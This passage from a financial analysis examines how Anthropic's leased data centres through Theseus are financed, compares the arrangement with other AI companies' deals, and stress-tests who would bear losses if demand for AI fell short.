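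A well-known customer or guarantor can matter more to lenders than the borrower itself. The rate on SpaceX's lease, for which lenders rely on SpaceX alone, is 8.28%, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt for Anthropic's first TPU vehicle, which Broadcom supports. On $10bn of debt, the difference is about $250m a year. CoreWeave is a much weaker company than SpaceX, but it borrowed $8.5bn at about 7% because Meta had signed the contract that would repay the loan.

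More chips may soon be available on lease. In its quarterly results, NVIDIA announced plans with six financial firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to raise over $500bn from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The plans still depended on final agreements. Four of the six firms are also among the companies behind SpaceX's lease, and Cape Fear Advisors couldn't establish whether that lease counts towards the $500bn.

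An owner can also rent out computing capacity it doesn't need. Besides its contract with Anthropic, SpaceX has agreed to provide Google with about 110,000 GPUs for $920m a month. Fortune (2026) calculated in July that the two contracts could bring in about $26bn a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Anthropic could do the same at a Theseus site only if its lease let it sublet.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

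The three largest cloud companies can pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses, so they can buy land and start building without a lease, a tenant or a construction loan. When they need more money, they can sell ordinary corporate bonds.

Unlike a lender to a single campus, an Amazon bondholder has a claim on the whole company, including its shops and existing data centres, so one empty building hardly matters. Companies like Amazon therefore usually pay less interest than a developer does. On a $13bn shell financed entirely by debt, each percentage point off the interest rate saves $130m a year.

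The owner records everything it buys on its balance sheet and spreads the cost over the years it uses the assets. If the equipment for one gigawatt costs $28bn and lasts five years, and the shell costs $13bn and lasts 30, this depreciation comes to about $6bn a year. But the owner pays most of the $41bn before the site opens.

Even these companies are struggling to pay for data centres with the cash their businesses generate. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections that they, along with Meta and Oracle, will spend over $800bn in 2026, more than their operations will bring in. For example, a company that earns $150bn in cash from its business and spends $180bn on data centres has to find $30bn by borrowing, selling shares or using its savings, and more if it also pays dividends.

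Leases are another way to close the gap. The same five companies had about $1.3tn of leases that had not yet started, according to their latest filings in November 2026. Alphabet's total grew by 53.2% in one quarter. Microsoft's leases are due to start between its 2027 and 2034 financial years.

Cash is probably not the only reason the cloud companies rent. They may also want to save time, since Sean finds that buildings and their power supply are delaying the leases. Microsoft's decision to take the space that OpenAI had turned down at Abilene fits this explanation. If some of the richest companies in the world rent from developers to save time, Anthropic's preference for renting looks less like a sign of financial weakness.

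The cloud companies that rent data centres also own many of them. They have experienced construction teams and can compare a landlord's price with their own costs. If rents rise too far, they can build more themselves. Anthropic has little experience of building, so it negotiates with landlords from a weaker position, although it can make them compete with each other.

### Theseus beside the alternatives

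In this table, the last column refers to the company that uses the data centre for its AI models, and "residual value" means the building's residual value.

| | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Length of commitment | Guarantor | Who keeps the residual value | On the AI developer's balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Abilene | Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Oracle | 15 years for Oracle; OpenAI has its own contract with Oracle | None named | The building's owners | Depends on whether the contract with Oracle contains a lease |
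| OpenAI in Ohio | SB Energy | Not disclosed; only Nvidia equipment | 20 years | Nvidia, up to $105bn for the first 4.25 GW | SB Energy, in which OpenAI has a stake | Lease liability as capacity opens |
| Meta at Hyperion | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Presumably Meta | Four years, renewable | Meta, with a limit, for 16 years | The venture, so a fifth goes to Meta | Its stake, then a lease liability for four years or more |
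| xAI and SpaceX | SpaceX | Partly SpaceX, partly lessors | About four and a half years for leased chips | None; SpaceX's own credit | SpaceX | Buildings, loans and liabilities for leased chips |
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon at their own sites | The company | The company | None | None needed | The company | The full cost as assets, and any bonds as debt |
| Anthropic with Theseus | Mainly Macquarie's funds and GIC | Probably not Theseus | "Long-term" | None disclosed | Theseus | Lease liability as buildings open |

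Theseus is most like OpenAI's arrangement in Ohio. In both, a separate company develops, owns and operates data centres for one AI developer, which signs the lease itself rather than going through a company like Oracle. The developer avoids paying a second company's profit, but the landlord's lenders have to rely on a young AI company to pay the rent, unless somebody else backs its payments.

OpenAI got that support from Nvidia and accepted a campus that can use only Nvidia's equipment. Theseus has no known restriction of this kind. Anthropic uses chips from four designers, so a 20-year commitment to one of them would limit its flexibility more than it limits OpenAI's. But Anthropic may face a similar choice if Theseus's lenders insist on a guarantee.

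Theseus's ownership could also resemble Hyperion's if Anthropic took a fifth of each project's equity. For a one-gigawatt shell with $3.9bn of equity, that stake would cost Anthropic $780m.

Hyperion and Theseus differ more clearly in who does the work. Meta manages the construction and the property at Hyperion, although it owns only 20%. At Theseus the landlord will operate the sites, which suits Anthropic because it has few builders of its own, but gives it less control over delays.

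The costs can't be compared because neither Theseus's rent nor SB Energy's is public. Lease length matters almost as much as rent. At the rent estimated for Hawesville and a 7% discount rate, the initial lease liability for a one-gigawatt shell would be about $24bn on a 20-year lease, $20bn on a 15-year lease like Oracle's, and $6.4bn on a four-year lease like Meta's.

A short lease would probably come with a residual value guarantee, so Anthropic could owe a large sum just after leaving. The Theseus partners haven't mentioned one. The phrase "long-term agreements" suggests they have chosen long leases instead, but Anthropic could have agreed to both a long lease and a guarantee.

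## Who bears the loss if demand for AI falls short?

Anthropic owes its rent even if its sales fall, so its own shareholders take the first loss. Theseus's owners and lenders lose money only if Anthropic stops paying, or if the building is worth too little when the lease ends. How much they lose depends first on how much Anthropic can absorb, and then on what a landlord could get for the building from someone else.

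### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1bn, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use Claude. Kahn notes that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8bn of future services, less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter.

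Much of the growth has come from existing customers. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Customers who raised their spending that quickly might also cut it quickly.

Most of Anthropic's compute contracts are much harder to leave. By Tully's count, 70% of the value of seven large contracts cannot be cancelled. About 76% of the broader official total from early November cannot be terminated and is not subject to conditions.

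Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to spending a minimum amount over several years. This makes its revenue safer, though the discounts also reduce it.

Revenue can also fall short even if customers use Claude as much as ever. Nolan found that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600m, equal to 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. In a price war, Anthropic would still need all its data centres but would earn less from each.

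### A 30% fall in revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2bn. Suppose it had planned for that amount but earned 30% less, with no change in costs. Its compute bill would still have been $18.8bn, made up of $8.9bn in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), and $9.9bn in the third quarter.

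The other costs in the table are estimates based on Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and the charges for matching donations. That profit was $1.62bn in the first half, according to Tully, and 15% of revenue in the third quarter.

| Nine months to 30 September 2026 | Actual revenue | Revenue 30% lower | Revenue 30% lower, no short-term compute in the third quarter |
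|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2bn | $23.3bn | $23.3bn |
| Compute | $18.8bn | $18.8bn | $13.8bn |
| Other costs (estimate) | $10.2bn | $10.2bn | $10.2bn |
| Adjusted operating result | $4.2bn | −$5.7bn | −$0.7bn |

After paying for compute, Anthropic had $14.4bn left for everything else. With 30% less revenue, it would have had $4.5bn, a fall of 69%.

The last column shows why short-term compute is useful despite its price. If Anthropic could drop this compute as soon as sales fell, the loss would nearly disappear. In practice, Anthropic would have to wait for initial periods and notice periods to end. On the other hand, the test slightly overstates the loss, because some costs, such as the fees Anthropic pays cloud companies for selling Claude, fall along with sales.

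Anthropic's reserves would easily cover a loss of $5.7bn. But its bills are about to rise steeply, with $70.7bn of commitments due in the year to September 2027, so a test based on past results understates the risk.

Suppose Anthropic's revenue levels off at the annual rate it had reached by the end of October, about $81bn according to Milwaukee Sun, other costs stay at their 2026 level, and the company neither borrows nor sells more shares. It starts with the $132bn of cash and short-term investments it held on 30 September, plus about $117bn from its November share sales.

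| October 2026 to December 2030 | Revenue of $81bn a year | Revenue 30% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $344bn | $241bn |
| Compute and infrastructure commitments | $452bn | $452bn |
| Other costs | $58bn | $58bn |
| Cash and investments at the start | $249bn | $249bn |
| Left at the end of 2030 | $83bn | −$20bn |

Anthropic could therefore survive four years without growth, but would run out of money in 2030 if revenue were also 30% lower. It could probably avoid the $20bn gap, because about $214bn of its commitments can be terminated or still depend on conditions. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), nearly all of that sum falls after September 2027, so there is time to cancel some of it.

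Both columns describe a very bad outcome for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter. Cape Fear Advisors' figures put revenue over the next four quarters at $193.6bn if that growth continued, and at $81.7bn on a slower path. A result 30% below the faster path would still be about $136bn, nearly twice the payments due that year. Missing a plan by 30% is dangerous only if Anthropic has signed contracts on the assumption that most of the plan will come true. Amodei says the company plans around a much lower case.

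Anthropic would probably keep paying its landlords through a slump of a year or two, and its shareholders would bear the cost. A slump in the 2030s would be riskier for the landlords, because the cash from the stock market listing may be gone by then and many years of rent would still be due.

### Five-year chips in 20-year buildings

The chip leases with Broadcom last five years, while some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts last 20. Anthropic must pay for both during the first five years. After that it can give up the chips, but it still has to pay for the power and data centres under the 20-year contracts.

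At the level estimated for Hawesville, rent on a one-gigawatt site would start at $1.8bn a year and rise by 3% annually. Computing equipment would cost about $6.7bn a year on the earlier figures. If Anthropic let the chip lease end after five years, it would get rid of most of the site's yearly cost but still owe about $39bn of the original $48bn in building rent.

To keep the site in use for all 20 years, Anthropic has to equip it three more times, for perhaps $28bn each time at today's prices. Investors would have to be willing to finance new chips in the early 2030s and twice after that, which the landlord can't control. Anthropic legally owes the rent whether or not the chips are replaced, but a tenant with several empty halls will find it harder to pay and may ask to renegotiate.

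The mismatch is better for the investors who pay for chips, since they should have most of their money back within five years. Lenders who finance a building depend on demand for much longer.

Power suppliers may be in the weakest position. Global Data Center Hub argues that a chip lessor can fall back on the chips, while a gas plant built for Anthropic's data centres has no such fallback. This is true of a plant that supplies only one campus, but one connected to the grid could sell its electricity to others, though perhaps at a lower price.

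### What the landlord could recover

Suppose Theseus builds that one-gigawatt shell for $13bn, using $9.1bn of debt and $3.9bn of equity. It borrows at 7% interest and repays the loan over 20 years in equal annual payments of $0.86bn. Anthropic pays rent for five years and then fails. By then the annual rent has risen to about $2.09bn, and Theseus still owes its lenders $7.8bn.

The table assumes that running the site costs 15% of Anthropic's rent and that this cost doesn't change with a new tenant.

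| New tenant's rent | Rent | Running costs | Loan payment | Left for the owners each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Anthropic's | $2.09bn | $0.31bn | $0.86bn | $0.92bn |
| 25% lower | $1.57bn | $0.31bn | $0.86bn | $0.40bn |
| 50% lower | $1.04bn | $0.31bn | $0.86bn | −$0.13bn |

A new tenant could pay 44% less rent than Anthropic and still cover the loan. The lenders are therefore fairly safe if the landlord finds a tenant quickly, because lower rent would mainly reduce the owners' profit.

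An empty building is much worse. If Theseus needed two years to find a tenant and had to spend 10% of the original cost on alterations, it would pay about $1.7bn to its lenders and $1.3bn to builders, plus the cost of looking after the site. That $3bn is more than three quarters of the equity the owners put in at the start. If each site belongs to its own special-purpose vehicle, the owners could refuse to put in more money and let the lenders take the building. If the lenders then sold it for $6bn, they would lose $1.8bn of the $7.8bn they were owed.

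The landlord could also claim money from Anthropic, but probably not the whole $39bn, because American bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim for future rent. With 15 years left on the lease, the limit is a little over two years' rent, or about $4.7bn, and the landlord would share whatever Anthropic had left with its other unsecured creditors. A bankrupt tenant can also choose which leases to keep. Anthropic would presumably keep its cheapest and most useful buildings and give up the rest.

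#### Why a purpose-built site may be hard to let

A Theseus site is designed for Anthropic's machines and may be in a remote place that Anthropic chose for its electricity. Remoteness matters little for training AI models, but more for a bank or a streaming service that wants computers near its users. The landlord could divide the building among smaller tenants, but would need more partitions, network connections and staff.

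If Anthropic failed, its landlords would also be competing with each other. The five Fluidstack sites and Hawesville have about 1.8 GW of power for computers. Riot Platforms' Rockdale campus would bring that to 2 GW. ServerNews' *GIC и Macquarie основали Theseus Infrastructure для обслуживания нужд Anthropic* (2026) names Anthropic as the tenant there, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. Much of this space could come onto the market in the same few months, along with anything Theseus had built.

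The owner's chances of finding another tenant would depend more on why Anthropic lost business than on the building's design. If customers left for OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more space and might want a finished data centre. If businesses decided that AI wasn't worth its price, every likely replacement tenant would also be trying to get out of leases.

### From the landlord to pension savers and Singapore

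Most of Macquarie's share of any equity loss would fall on its clients, because the money it invests comes from funds it manages. Macquarie would lose fees, some of its reputation and whatever it had invested alongside them. Neither the funds nor their investors have been publicly identified, so we can't say which pension savers are exposed.

Any one saver would probably lose little. If a $100bn pension fund had $200m in Theseus through Macquarie and lost all of it, its assets would fall by 0.2%. The employer might have to cover that loss if the scheme promises a fixed pension, while members would bear it if their pensions depend on investment returns.

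But the same pension fund may hold bonds that finance data centres, shares in technology companies and shares in Anthropic. These would all lose value in a general AI slump, so savers could lose more than the fund's stake in Theseus.

GIC would similarly lose as both a landlord and a shareholder, and the final loss would fall on Singapore's reserves. GIC invests in many countries and industries, and Singapore's government bases its spending from the reserves on their expected long-term return, so one failed landlord would hardly affect a year's budget.

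If another company guaranteed the rent, it would pay before Theseus's owners or lenders lost anything, up to the limit of its promise.

### What renting shifts to investors

Theseus's investors normally bear the risk of cost overruns and of a low final value, as well as part of the loss if Anthropic fails.

As long as Anthropic can pay, though, it bears the risk of weak demand. Renting can even increase its loss. In the example, the rent still owed after five years has a present value of about $23bn at a 7% discount rate. If Anthropic had bought the shell for $13bn in cash, the most it could have lost on the building is that $13bn plus the cost of upkeep.

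Subletting would reduce the tenant's loss, but Anthropic would meet the same problems as a landlord looking for a tenant.

Renting therefore gives Anthropic some protection if demand collapses, but little if demand is only somewhat weaker than expected. In an ordinary bad year, Macquarie's funds and GIC would receive the same rent as in a good one. This suits investors who want steady income, but it means Anthropic has to keep large reserves even though someone else paid for the building.

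### Warnings about AI debt

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) worry more about the links between AI companies than about any single landlord. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article for the IMF, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) examined 14 "circular" deals since 2023, in which a supplier gives an AI company money or helps it to borrow, and the AI company promises to buy from the supplier. The deals involved about $300bn of equity and $650bn of debt, in return for $1.4tn of future revenue.

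Such links could spread a loss. Google, for example, is Anthropic's shareholder, cloud supplier and rent guarantor, and could lose in all three roles at once if Anthropic's sales collapsed. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that if a company that receives such investment got into trouble, its suppliers' revenue forecasts would fall and the debt behind the deals would weaken.

Theseus looks less circular than this, but it still depends on one tenant, whose own finances are part of the circle.

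The Bank of England has given two warnings this autumn. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said in October that "not everybody always wins" (Dina, *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 2026). The Bank then put AI debt issued so far in 2026 at about $450bn. In late November it estimated that the hyperscalers alone would sell over $305bn of bonds in the year, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

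The November report also put the hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4tn. This figure includes debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and isn't a forecast of losses (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Theseus's financing is opaque in that outsiders can't tell how much it will borrow or from whom.

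Lenders could also pull back before demand falls. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centres, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This looks exaggerated, because TeraWulf was still preparing a $5bn bond sale in December, and Musk's SpaceX sells compute to Anthropic and benefits if other suppliers can't borrow. But Anthropic warns in its amended filing that capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers lose access to finance. In that case Anthropic would be short of compute, and developers who had already bought land and equipment would bear much of the loss.

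### How strong are the replies?

Compute is scarce, and in mid-2026 Anthropic earned about two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. Even at the lower third-quarter ratio, revenue could fall 42% and still cover the cost of compute, though Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills.

The ratio is encouraging but very recent. In 2025 as a whole, compute cost 160% of revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub, so Anthropic earned about 62 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. A lender can't infer much from a few good quarters about Anthropic's finances in the tenth year of a lease.

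Theseus may not find new tenants as quickly as the landlord at Abilene did when Microsoft replaced OpenAI during a shortage. By the time Theseus has buildings to re-let, many of the hyperscalers' $1.3tn of unstarted leases will have begun, and the shortage may have ended.

Power is a better reason for confidence, because a company that can't wait for a new grid connection may accept a data centre that another tenant designed. Even if AI developers stopped expanding, ordinary cloud companies could use some of the space at a lower rent. In the example, the landlord would need only about $1.2bn a year from a new tenant to cover its loan and running costs, and less if Theseus had borrowed less than 70% of the cost.
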